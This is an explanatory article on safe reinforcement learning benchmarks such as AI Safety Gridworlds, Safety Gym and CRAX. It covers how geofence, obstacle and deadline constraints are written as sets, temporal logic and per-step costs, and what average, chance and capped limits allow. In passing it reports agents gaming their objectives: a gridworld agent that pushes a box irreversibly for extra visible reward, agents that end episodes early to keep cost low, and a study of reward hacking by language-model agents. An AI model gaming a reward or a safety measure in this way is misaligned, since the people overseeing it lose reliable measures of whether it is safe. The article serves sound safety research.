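# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks with geofence, obstacle and reachability constraints

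## What does a safe reinforcement learning benchmark test?

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain harmful behavior, or keep it within a stated limit, both during training and afterwards. Researchers compare methods on a benchmark, a shared set of simulated tasks with fixed rules and measures. They record how well the agent performs each task and how often it breaks the safety rule. In many of these tasks, a simulated robot, car or drone must reach a destination within a fixed number of steps while staying inside a permitted region and avoiding obstacles.

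### Trial and error

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (for a drone, its position, speed and battery charge), a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward for every transition. At each time step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's rule for picking actions, usually a neural network, is its policy, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Many algorithms discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

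The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it has to learn what its actions do by taking them, including the ones that turn out badly. Agents often explore by acting at random some fraction of the time, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) notes that these random actions are not guaranteed to be safe.

Exploration does no harm in a board game. But a robot that works next to people should never injure anyone while it explores, according to Ray, Achiam and Amodei in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper that introduced the Safety Gym benchmark. Most of the field's successes up to then had come from simulators, where a crash hurts no one. Ray and colleagues expected that the difficulty of simulating people and other complex systems would push training into the real world, so they wanted to measure safety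 throughout learning as well as at the end. An agent may still pick an unsafe action after it has stopped exploring, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*.

### One delivery flight, three constraints

The same article uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone must carry a parcel to a landing pad under three constraints. It must stay inside the area where its operator may fly (a geofence), avoid touching any building, crane, cable or other aircraft (an obstacle constraint), and reach the pad before the battery runs out. The last is a step-bounded reachability constraint, which requires the drone to enter a given set of states, here standing on the pad, within a given number of steps. With 30 minutes of charge and one command per second, the limit is 1,800 steps. A task that combines a set of states to reach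 with a set to avoid is called a reach-avoid task.

These demands compete because flying around a building uses up charge, and the shortest route to the pad may leave the permitted area. Step counts also matter for states that the drone should not reach, for example when checking whether a gust could carry it into a wall within the next h steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests the mission time, battery life or the duration of a safety procedure as natural choices for h.

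Delivery drones sometimes hit obstacles. In November 2026, an Amazon drone in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, caught a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away from a delivery, lost a propeller and came down on the garage next door, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an investigation. Ryan, in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, lists earlier collisions of the same model with an apartment block, a cable and a construction crane, which two aircraft hit minutes apart. These are failures of obstacle avoidance, whatever software flew the drones. Some of the obstacles are difficult because cables are thin, cranes are temporary, and a map of buildings may well show neither.

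The geofence needs a closer definition, because the word covers several things. Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, a paper on keeping road vehicles inside a polygon, describe geofencing as the use of virtual geographic boundaries to govern where a vehicle may operate at all. Collision avoidance, by contrast, deals with objects. A keep-in fence requires the vehicle to remain in a region, and a keep-out fence requires it to stay out of one. For a car the region is flat; for a drone it is a volume with a floor and a ceiling. Yu and Scheidegger then sort geofences along three independent axes:

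- Static or dynamic: a static fence is a fixed region on a digital map, while a dynamic one is temporary or changes with circumstances, as around road works.
- Hard or soft: the vehicle must never cross a hard fence, while a soft one has a buffer zone in which the system adapts its response to the estimated risk.
- Passive or active: a passive fence warns the driver or planner and leaves the decision there, while an active one brakes or steers.

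In January 2025 the drone maker DJI changed the geofence in its US flight apps from active to passive. The apps still warn operators about restricted zones, now called "Enhanced Warning Zones", but no longer stop them from flying in, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI based the change on the principle, stated in its *Get The Facts*, that the operator bears final responsibility.

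A simulated fence in a benchmark does not physically stop the robot. In Safety Gym, for instance, a "hazard" is a circle on the floor that the robot can drive across, and the simulator only records a violation. Any enforcement has to come from the method under test.

### What a benchmark fixes

Two results are comparable only if the same things were held constant in both, starting with the environment (the simulator, vehicle, task and layout). Ray and colleagues randomise the layout at the start of every episode so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising one path.

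The constraint is expressed as a cost, a number that the simulator issues at each step separately from the reward. In Safety Gym, the cost is by default 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost does not exceed a set limit. The benchmark does not test for unsafe behavior that the cost leaves out. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the example of a cost that registers only collisions. An agent can satisfy the limit with obstacles of the size it trained on, yet have no guaranteed clearance from larger ones.

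An agent's performance depends partly on what it observes, which may be exact positions and speeds, distance readings, or only a camera image. *CRAX* (2026), a hardware-accelerated benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, offers both state and camera observations. Agents that learned from images earned less reward and kept the constraints less well than those given state observations, and they left most of the tasks unsolved.

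One step budget limits the length of each episode and is part of the task, like the drone's battery. A second limits the total experience the agent may gather in training. Leike and colleagues used 100 steps per episode and one million training steps in their experiments.

Return measures how well the agent does the job. For safety, Ray and colleagues report the average total cost per episode, which at the end of training describes the final policy, and the cost rate, which covers the whole of training and is the sum of all costs so far divided by the number of steps. If training episodes average 100 steps and the limit is a total cost of 2 per episode, the average cost per episode during training was within the limit only if the cost rate was at most 0.02. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate is imperfect, since a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can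 have the same cost rate as a steady one. They rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, regardless of return.

### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Subtracting points from an agent's reward whenever it enters a zone is the obvious way to keep it out, but a small calculation shows how this differs from a constraint. The calculation uses the reward scheme of the gridworlds: +50 for reaching the goal, −1 for every step, and an end after at most 100 steps. A forbidden zone lies between the drone and its pad, the drone can take three routes, and it loses p points for each step inside the zone.

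| Route | Steps | Steps in the zone | Return without penalty | Return at p = 3 | Return at p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 8 | 3 | 42 | 33 | 27 |
| Across a corner | 18 | 1 | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| All the way round | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

At p = 3, the drone earns more by flying straight across the zone, because it loses 9 points in penalties but saves 12 by avoiding a detour. At p = 5, it takes a detour. If a building site then lengthens both detours by ten steps, a detour earns only 20 while the straight route still earns 27, so the same penalty no longer keeps the drone out of the zone. A constraint that assigns a cost of 1 to each step in the zone and sets the limit at 0 would still make the straight route inadmissible, whatever its return.

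A very large penalty causes a different problem when outcomes are partly random. Suppose that on one flight in ten, a gust pushes the drone into the zone for a single step, even when it takes the detour. With p = 1,500, the original 20-step detour earns 30 − 150 = −120 on average, whereas hovering at the start until time runs out earns −100, so the agent learns to hover. Ray and colleagues describe both failures, where the penalty is too small to deter or so severe that the agent may learn nothing, and point out that a designer cannot work out the right penalty before training. They add that even the right penalty applies to the policy at the end of training and does not account for a requirement to be safe throughout training.

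For some limits no penalty is right. Suppose the rule tolerates one step in the zone. The corner route is then the best of the permitted ones, with 32 points against 30. But it beats the way round only if p is below 2, and it beats the straight route only if p is above 5, so no value of p ever selects it. (A policy that may choose its route by lot does better still: if it flies straight across on one flight in three and goes round on the others, its expected cost is 1 and its expected return 34. Few operators would call that safe, and it meets the limit.)

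Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for the simple problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but a fixed penalty on sin x drives x to an end of the interval, whatever the penalty's weight. They also argue that penalties make accountability harder, because lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see and contest a change to a stated limit.

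Ramirez and colleagues do not extend this to soft preferences, where the designer wants a trade-off, or to classical penalty methods, which penalize only the excess over a limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), however, these penalty methods often need large or problem-specific weights and can make the agent overcautious. With constraints, the designer must still specify what counts as harm. If the designer forgets to count cables, an agent well within its limit may still fly into one. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from one function to another. They answer, partly as a conjecture, that a rule such as not striking people should transfer between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product.

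Constrained learning and shielding are two families of methods that start from the constraint. Constrained learning trains a policy to maximise return while keeping its expected cost under the limit. The guarantee holds only in expectation, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes such methods as unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses. Shielding adds a separate component, the shield, to check each action against the safety requirement before the vehicle executes it. The shield removes or replaces unsafe actions, often by handing control to a simple trusted controller, and otherwise lets the learned policy act.

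### Where the benchmarks came from

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published the gridworlds in November 2017, writing that no comprehensive set of environments for AI safety problems yet existed. They deliberately kept the grids small, at most ten cells by ten, and regarded them as a minimal check, because an algorithm that misbehaves there is unlikely to behave well in harder environments. Each environment has a visible reward and a hidden performance function that scores what the designers want. In one, a box blocks the direct way to the goal, and the quick route pushes it into a corner from which it cannot be retrieved. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the quick route earns 45 points of visible reward against 43 for the careful one, but only 35 on the hidden measure, so an agent that maximises visible reward will push the box into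 the corner.

Another gridworld is closer to a geofence. A robot that is not waterproof must cross an island to reach its goal. It receives its distance from the nearest water as extra information and must keep that distance above zero, even while it is learning.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems. It defines safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification in temporal logic (a formal language for requirements over time) during both learning and execution. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, because the states to avoid include every one from which a fall is inevitable.

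By 2019 researchers had many methods but no common way to compare them. Ray and colleagues observed that papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, and that only one of the gridworlds was meant for measuring safe exploration. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps the task reward separate from the safety cost, as the standard formalism, and released Safety Gym with 18 constrained environments. They stressed that they were recommending a way to state the problem, not a particular algorithm. Seven years later, *CRAX* still scores safety only by expected cumulative cost, and lists the absence of other formulations as a limitation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the gridworlds to test language models. The models receive the grid as text, along with their own identity and the available actions, but are not told the goal, the reward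 or what is dangerous.

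## How are geofence, obstacle and reachability constraints written as mathematics?

The delivery drone's three constraints are defined by sets of states: those it may occupy, those it must avoid and those it must reach. Checking the current state is enough for a geofence or an obstacle. A deadline applies to a whole sequence of states, and temporal logic can express this requirement. Most benchmarks then reduce the constraint to a cost at each step, which loses part of the original requirement.

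### Regions as sets of states

In their paper on recovery-based shielding, Goodall and Belardinelli build constraints from two shapes. A box confines each coordinate x_i of the state to an interval, a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i. A convex polytope is the set of points x that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A and the matching entry of b define one flat side. Either shape can be an inclusion constraint, which keeps the state inside, or an exclusion constraint, which keeps it outside. The safe set is the inclusion region minus the obstacles.

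The fence around a square test field 100 m on a side can be written as the inequalities x ≤ 100, −x ≤ 0, y ≤ 100 and −y ≤ 0. If a road cuts off one corner, the fence needs another inequality, say x + y ≤ 160. The point (90, 80) lies inside the square but breaks this inequality because its coordinates add to 170. A tower that occupies the area from 40 to 60 m in both x and y adds an exclusion constraint.

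The tower makes the safe set non-convex. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, but here (20, 50) and (80, 50) are both safe while the point halfway between them is inside the tower. The set of safe routes is also non-convex, because averaging a route that passes the tower on the left with one that passes it on the right gives a route through the tower. Optimisation methods that rely on convexity do not apply directly. A site whose fence has an inward corner, such as an L-shaped site, is not convex either. The designer can describe it as a rectangle with an obstacle in one corner, so a keep-out fence and a crane have the same mathematical form.

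The state usually includes more than position, so a box constraint can also cap speed or altitude. The state normally describes the vehicle as a point, so the designer has to enlarge every obstacle and shrink the fence by the vehicle's radius.

Another way to describe a region is by the sign of a function. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on reaching a goal safely at the lowest running cost, defines the goal as the states where g(x) ≤ 0 and the unsafe set as those where h(x) > 0. For a round tower with centre c and radius r, h(x) = r − |x − c| is positive inside the tower, zero at the wall and negative outside. Its absolute value is the distance to the wall, which a yes-or-no test does not provide.

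All these tests check the constraints only at each time step. A drone that flies at 15 m/s and receives one command per second covers 15 m between checks, so it could pass through a cable without the tests detecting contact. Simulators normally use much shorter steps. The simplest robot in *CRAX*, a sphere called Point, moves in steps of 0.008 seconds.

### Requirements over time

Temporal logic works with labels such as "hazard", "inside" and "goal". A labelling function assigns to each state the labels that are true there, so that a run of the agent becomes a sequence of labels. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use linear temporal logic over finite traces, a version suited to episodes that end. Its main operators are G (always), F (eventually) and U (until), and the sign ¬ means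 "not". The basic constraints are then short:

- G ¬hazard: the agent is never in a hazard.
- ¬hazard U goal: the agent reaches the goal at some step and is in no hazard at any earlier step.
- F≤k goal: the agent reaches the goal within k steps.

The "until" operator can also take a step bound. Under the definition in TU Graz's *Probabilistic Model Checking PCTL and MDPs* (2024), a run satisfies ¬hazard U≤k goal if the goal holds at some step j between 0 and k and the hazard holds at no step before j. The whole delivery mission can be written as (inside ∧ ¬obstacle) U≤1800 pad, where ∧ means "and".

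Constraints that look alike can classify the same run differently. The documentation of MASA, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, describes a reach-avoid constraint as reaching the target while never visiting an unsafe set, but writes it as ¬avoid U reach. A drone that lands on the pad and then rolls into a hazard violates the description but satisfies the formula. The two agree if the episode ends at the goal. Definitions of "until" also differ on whether the condition before it must still hold at the moment the goal is reached. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses a definition of signal temporal logic in which it must. Landing on a pad that lies partly inside a hazard could therefore count as a success under one definition and a failure under the other.

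Signal temporal logic applies to continuous quantities and attaches a time interval to each operator. Yüksel and colleagues use it for requirements such as regular recharging. If time is in seconds, G[0,1800] F[0,300] charger means that at every moment of the first half-hour, the drone will be at the charger at some point within the next five minutes. An episode must last at least 2,100 seconds to evaluate this formula, because a visit may still be due when the half-hour ends.

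A deadline also turns a reachability requirement into a safety property. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a later paper on shielding, uses the standard definition of a safety property, under which every violation becomes final after a finite number of steps. "Never enter the hazard" is a safety property because the first step inside violates it permanently. "Eventually reach the goal" is not, since an agent that has not arrived might still do so. "Reach the goal within k steps" is a safety property because an agent that has not arrived after k steps has failed, whatever it does later. Methods built for safety properties can therefore handle deadlines too.

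### Three meanings of "within k steps"

Papers use step-bounded reachability for at least three different requirements. These requirements are easy to confuse because each combines a set of states with a number of steps, but a longer horizon doesn't affect them all the same way.

| Name used here | Requirement | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Reach the goal within k steps, avoiding hazards on the way | Easier to meet |
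| Look-ahead | Do not enter the forbidden set within the next h steps | Harder to meet |
| Recovery | Be able to return to an invariant set within N steps without a violation | Easier to meet |

In control theory, a reach-avoid problem usually has a deadline. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (2014) maximizes the probability of reaching a target set within a given horizon while staying in a safe set. The minimum-cost version from 2024 has no deadline, so the method has to choose the arrival time.

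If a vehicle's motion is simple enough, a short calculation can check whether it will meet a deadline. Yüksel and colleagues consider a drone that must reach a moving charger whose future path is unknown. They add the farthest the charger could drive in the time left to its current distance, then divide by the drone's top speed minus the strongest disturbance to get the worst-case flight time. If the charger is 40 m away and can drive at 2 m/s, and the drone can fly at 10 m/s against gusts of up to 2 m/s, then with 12 seconds left the worst-case distance is 64 m and the flight takes 8 seconds, which leaves 4 seconds to spare. With 6 seconds left, the worst-case distance is 52 m and the flight takes 6.5 seconds, so the drone is no longer guaranteed to arrive in time. The calculation assumes that the drone can instantly fly at full speed in any direction. Yüksel and colleagues note that other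 vehicles would need extra time to turn.

Shields mostly use look-ahead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) gives the example query Pmin=? [F<=15 "unsafe"], which computes the lowest probability of entering an unsafe state within 15 steps. The minimum is over all policies, so the result is the risk for an agent that acts as safely as possible from now on. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same assumption about the agent's later decisions. The agent's actual policy may be less safe, in which case the risk is higher than the computed value.

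A look-ahead limit also does not cap the risk of a whole flight. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the next h steps and does not count the risk the agent has already taken. If each 30-step stretch of an 1,800-step flight carried an independent risk of 1%, the risk for the whole flight would be about 45%.

Recovery is defined using an invariant set, a set of states in which a given controller can keep the system forever. Goodall and Belardinelli call a state recoverable if the agent can take one action from the learned policy, then switch to the backup policy and return to the invariant set within N steps, without leaving the safe set. The agent doesn't have to return as long as it remains able to.

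Look-ahead and recovery can disagree because too short a horizon makes look-ahead miss real dangers but makes recovery overcautious. For example, a car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s that cannot steer and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, which takes 25 steps in a simulator that runs ten steps per second. At 22 m from the wall, the car cannot avoid a crash, but a ten-step look-ahead detects no danger because the braking car covers only 16 m in that time. The crash happens in the 17th step, so the horizon must be at least 17 steps long to detect it. At 30 m, the car can still stop, but a recovery test with N = 20 rejects the state because the backup policy needs 25 steps.

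Goodall and Belardinelli assume in *RECREG* that some finite horizon is long enough to reveal every action whose eventual risk is too high. They suggest finding it from knowledge of the system or by increasing it until the agent reaches the desired level of safety. A car's stopping distance gives such a horizon, but a drone that drifts slowly towards a fence may need a much longer one.

### A corridor with five cells

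The look-ahead probability follows from a short recursion. Let P_k(s) be the lowest probability of entering the hazard within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is the hazard. It is 0 if s is a goal where the episode ends, or if s is any other safe state and k = 0. In all other cases,

P_k(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. In words, the agent takes the action with the lowest average risk over the states where it might land, with one step fewer to go.

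In a corridor of cells 0 to 4, cell 0 is the hazard and ends the episode. Cell 4 is the goal and is absorbing, so an agent that reaches it stays there. In cells 1 to 3, the agent chooses left or right and moves one cell, but with probability 0.1 it moves in the opposite direction. Choosing right is always safest, so the recursion becomes P_k(s) = 0.9 · P_{k−1}(s + 1) + 0.1 · P_{k−1}(s − 1).

With one step to go, only cell 1 is dangerous, because an agent there can slip with probability 0.1. With two steps, an agent in cell 2 can slip twice, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With three steps, an agent in cell 1 can slip immediately, or move to cell 2 and then slip twice, which gives a total probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. An agent in cell 3 would have to slip three times in a row, which has probability 0.001.

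| Steps allowed | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.0118 | 0.001 |
| No limit | 0.1110 | 0.0122 | 0.0012 |

A shield compares these numbers with its threshold. They apply to an agent that tries to stay safe. If an agent in cell 2 always heads left instead, its probability of entering the hazard within three steps rises from 0.01 to 0.81.

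The deadline version replaces the minimum with a maximum and starts with values of 1 at the goal and 0 at the hazard. From cell 2, the best chance of reaching the goal within two steps is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Allowing a third step doesn't change this, because every path from cell 2 to cell 4 has an even number of moves. A fourth step leaves time to correct one slip and raises the chance to 0.9558. With no deadline, the chance is 0.9878, which is 1 minus the 0.0122 in the table.

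The recursion needs known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. A drone with three position and three velocity coordinates, each divided into 50 intervals, has more than 15 billion states. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* seeks approximations because the number of states grows so quickly with the number of coordinates.

### Why a deadline needs a step counter

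In the corridor, moving right is best no matter how much time is left, so the agent does not need to know the time. The remaining time matters if an agent in cell 2 can also leap, which lands it on the goal with probability 0.7 and in the hazard otherwise. With two steps left, walking is better because it succeeds with probability 0.81. With one step left, walking cannot reach the goal in time, so only leaping can succeed.

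An agent that starts in cell 2 with three steps left and knows the remaining time should walk first, then leap if it is back in cell 2 with one step left. This policy succeeds with probability 0.936. An agent that sees only its cell must follow the same rule on every visit to cell 2, and its probability of success is at most about 0.81, even if it chooses randomly between walking and leaping. The best action depends on the remaining time as well as the cell, so the cell alone is not a complete state. Benchmarks have the same problem if they end episodes after a fixed number of steps but leave the remaining time out of the agent's observation.

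The remedy is to include the remaining time in the state. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) does this and also makes the target and avoid sets absorbing. The highest reach-avoid probability then equals the best expected return for a suitable reward, so an ordinary learning algorithm can search for it. In the corridor, that reward is 1 for entering cell 4 and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The state also needs to include the remaining time when obstacles move on a timetable, because a cell that is safe now may not be safe ten steps later.

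Temporal logic has a general version of this counter. Software can translate a safety formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the labels step by step and stores only the information needed to check the formula. Pairing each state of the environment with a state of the automaton gives a larger MDP, the product MDP. Breaking the formula means entering one of the product MDP's unsafe states, so the same recursion applies because the constraint now depends only on the current state.

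Goodall and Belardinelli test this on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers while its oxygen runs down. One of their rules requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its automaton has 31 states, most of which only count steps. Another rule, which forbids running out of oxygen, being hit, and surfacing without a diver, needs only five states because it involves no counting. For the delivery drone, a counter from 1,800 down to 0 would multiply the number of states by 1,801. In the Seaquest experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli avoid building the product by using a neural network with memory to track the past. But the network has to learn to count, and their guarantees depend on how accurate the learned model is.

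### From violations to costs

Most benchmarks give the agent a cost at each step instead of a formula. The simplest cost is an indicator, the 1-or-0 cost that Safety Gym uses by default. *CRAX* uses indicators for touching a solid obstacle and, in its Circle task, for leaving the permitted region. Other costs grow as the agent moves deeper into a forbidden area. For a round hazard of radius r whose centre is at distance d, *CRAX* uses max(0, 1 − d/r), which rises from 0 at the edge to 1 at the centre. This is the function h from above, divided by the radius and cut off at zero. In a task where a two-legged robot must place its feet carefully, *CRAX* squares this value.

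The choice affects which violations an agent will try hardest to avoid. For a hazard with a radius of 1 m and a weight of 1 on each cost, the costs per step are:

| Distance from the centre | Indicator | Linear in depth | Squared depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 m | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 m | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The *CRAX* experiments use a cost limit of 25 per episode. Within that limit, an agent could move along the edge of this hazard at 0.9 m for 25 steps under the indicator cost, 250 under the linear cost and 2,500 under the squared cost. A graded cost falls as the agent backs out, which makes it easier for a learning algorithm to find the way out. It suits a soft fence, while the indicator is closer to the rule of a hard one. *CRAX* uses both types in its Goal task, where round hazards have graded costs and square ones have indicators.

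Adding costs makes the task a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A CMDP has the states S, actions A, transition probabilities P and reward r of an ordinary MDP, plus a cost function c, a cost limit d and a discount factor γ. For a policy π that starts in state s, the expected return is V(s) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] and the expected total cost is C(s) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)]. The problem is to find the policy with the highest V(s) among those with C(s) ≤ d.

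Discounting suits rewards better than violations. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start. *CRAX* defines its constraint with discounted costs but evaluates the final policies on the undiscounted total, so the cost it reports differs from the cost in its constraint.

### What a summed cost leaves out

A summed cost does not show how violations are spread across flights. Suppose one drone spends a single step outside the fence on every flight, while another stays inside for 99 flights and spends 100 steps outside on the hundredth. Both have an average cost of 1 per flight, so both satisfy a CMDP constraint with that limit. But the first drone never satisfies the formula "always inside", while the second satisfies it on 99% of flights.

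If each violating step costs 1 and there is no discounting, the share of flights with any violation cannot exceed the average cost per flight, so only a limit below 1 restricts that share. A limit of 0.01 guarantees that, on average, at least 99% of flights have no violation, but a limit of 25 allows a violation on every flight. With graded costs, even a limit of 0.01 does not give this guarantee, because a shallow intrusion can have a cost near zero.

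The constraint also omits the goal. A drone that hovers at its starting point has zero cost and satisfies any limit, although it fails "not hazard until goal". In a CMDP, only the reward encourages the drone to fly to the pad, so the designer must again set the size of a reward to get a required result. A cost that depends only on the current state also cannot express order or timing, such as the rule that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

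MASA's *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* describes how the library turns an automaton into a cost function, with a cost of 1 when the automaton enters its unsafe state. If the agent incurs this cost at most once per episode and the cost is not discounted, the expected total is the probability of breaking the rule that the automaton encodes. Limiting that total to 0.01 therefore requires the agent to keep the rule with probability at least 0.99. This also works for deadlines, provided that the agent can observe the automaton's state. The backup policy in *RECREG* learns from a cost of this kind, with a form of discounting that counts early and late violations equally.

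Other requirements cannot be expressed as the probability of avoiding a set of states. For example, at every point of the flight, the chance of getting back to the pad within 60 steps must be at least 95%. This places one probability inside another requirement. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express it. However, *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) reports that most methods for building controllers accept only probabilistic avoidance.

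MASA's *Constraints Tour* scores the same labels under several definitions of safety, and two simple flights are enough to separate them. One drone leaves the fence for 2 of its 200 steps and then lands on the pad. The other hovers inside the fence for all 200. With a cost of 1 for each step outside, a limit of 5 on the total and a limit of 5% on the share of unsafe steps, the results are:

| Flight | Total cost | Share of unsafe steps | Always inside | Inside until pad |
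|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fence briefly, then lands | Pass (2) | Pass (1%) | Fail | Fail |
| Hovers inside the fence | Pass (0) | Pass (0%) | Pass | Fail |

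## Must a constraint hold on average, with high probability or always?

A drone that leaves its geofence for 2 steps in 200 counts as safe under some definitions but not others, so a designer has to decide how strictly a constraint must hold as well as what it forbids. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations. The table gives the main ones, where c_t is the cost at step t, T is the last step, E is an average over all the flights a policy might produce, and P is a probability.

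| Requirement | Formula | Meaning for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d | Over many flights, the total cost averages at most d |
| Chance constraint | P(s_t is unsafe for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of flights contains any violation |
| Per-step bound | E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t for every t | At each step, the cost averages at most ξ_t |
| Capped total | P(Σ γ^t c_t ≤ d) = 1 | No flight has a total cost above d |
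| No violation | P(s_t is unsafe for some t ≤ T) = 0 | No flight contains a violation |

Requiring zero violations is the strictest of the five requirements, since a policy that meets it also meets the other four. Those four cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. Of the two drones that average one step outside the fence per flight, one spends 100 steps outside on one flight in a hundred, and the other spends one step outside on every flight. A chance constraint with δ = 1% accepts only the first, while a cap of 1 on the steps outside on each flight accepts only the second.

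The cap also changes the answer to the earlier problem of three routes around a forbidden zone. With an average limit of 1, the best policy chose its route at random and flew straight across on one flight in three. Capping each flight at 1 rules this out, because a straight crossing counts as 3 toward the limit, so the corner route becomes the best choice.

A per-step bound restricts when violations can occur. A drone that always leaves the fence at step 500 has an average cost of 1 at that step, while one that leaves at a random step of a 1,000-step flight has an average cost of 0.001 at every step. Wachi and colleagues point out that varying the threshold from step to step can represent a speed limit that changes along a road. They also show that a cap on total cost is equivalent to a series of per-step limits, each equal to the amount left under the cap. With no discounting and a cap of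 5, a drone that has already incurred a cost of 3 may incur at most 2 on its next step.

### What a limit of 25 allows

Most benchmark results use the average total cost. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) run navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, for 1,000 steps. The cost limit is 25, as in *CRAX*.

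If each violating step costs 1, this limit allows violations in 2.5% of all steps. A policy counted as safe can therefore touch an obstacle 25 times in every episode. It can also complete 39 episodes without a violation and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside a hazard, because the average cost is still 25 per episode.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) tests constrained policy optimization (CPO), a widely used constrained-learning algorithm, on a Safety Gymnasium task where a robot circles between walls it must not cross. CPO ended training with an average cost of 13.23 per episode. This is about half the limit, but since each violating step has a cost of 1, the robot still violated the constraint on roughly 13 steps in an average episode. The paper proposes an additional measure based on the longest run of consecutive steps with a cost, which distinguishes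 brief violations from sustained ones. It also warns that agents may learn to end episodes early where the environment allows it, because short episodes accumulate little cost.

### From an average to a probability

An average limit below 1 restricts the share of flights with a violation because of a rule known as the union bound or Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Applied to the events "the drone is unsafe at step t", the rule gives

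P(any violation) ≤ Σ P(s_t is unsafe) = E[number of unsafe steps].

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, the probability of any unsafe step is at most the expected total cost. Limiting that expected total to 0.01 therefore enforces a chance constraint that allows at most a 1% probability of violation.

Wachi and colleagues call the average limit a conservative approximation of the chance constraint. Every policy that meets the limit also meets the chance constraint, but the limit excludes some policies that meet the chance constraint. The expected number of unsafe steps equals the probability of a violation multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in flights that have one. The drone with the rare 100-step excursions meets a 1% chance constraint, but its average number of unsafe steps is 100 times the limit of 0.01. If the episode ends at the first violation,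 the expected number of unsafe steps equals the probability of a violation, so the limit excludes no policy that meets the chance constraint.

The union bound can also be used to set a risk limit for each step. If an operator accepts a violation on 1% of flights and each flight has 1,000 steps, splitting that risk evenly allows each step a violation probability of 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

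Goodall and Belardinelli use this calculation in their recovery-based shield. At each step, the probability of returning to the invariant set must be at least 1 minus that step's tolerance, and the tolerances add up to the budget for the whole run. The union bound does not assume that the risks at different steps are independent, which matters outdoors because one gust can affect many steps in a row.

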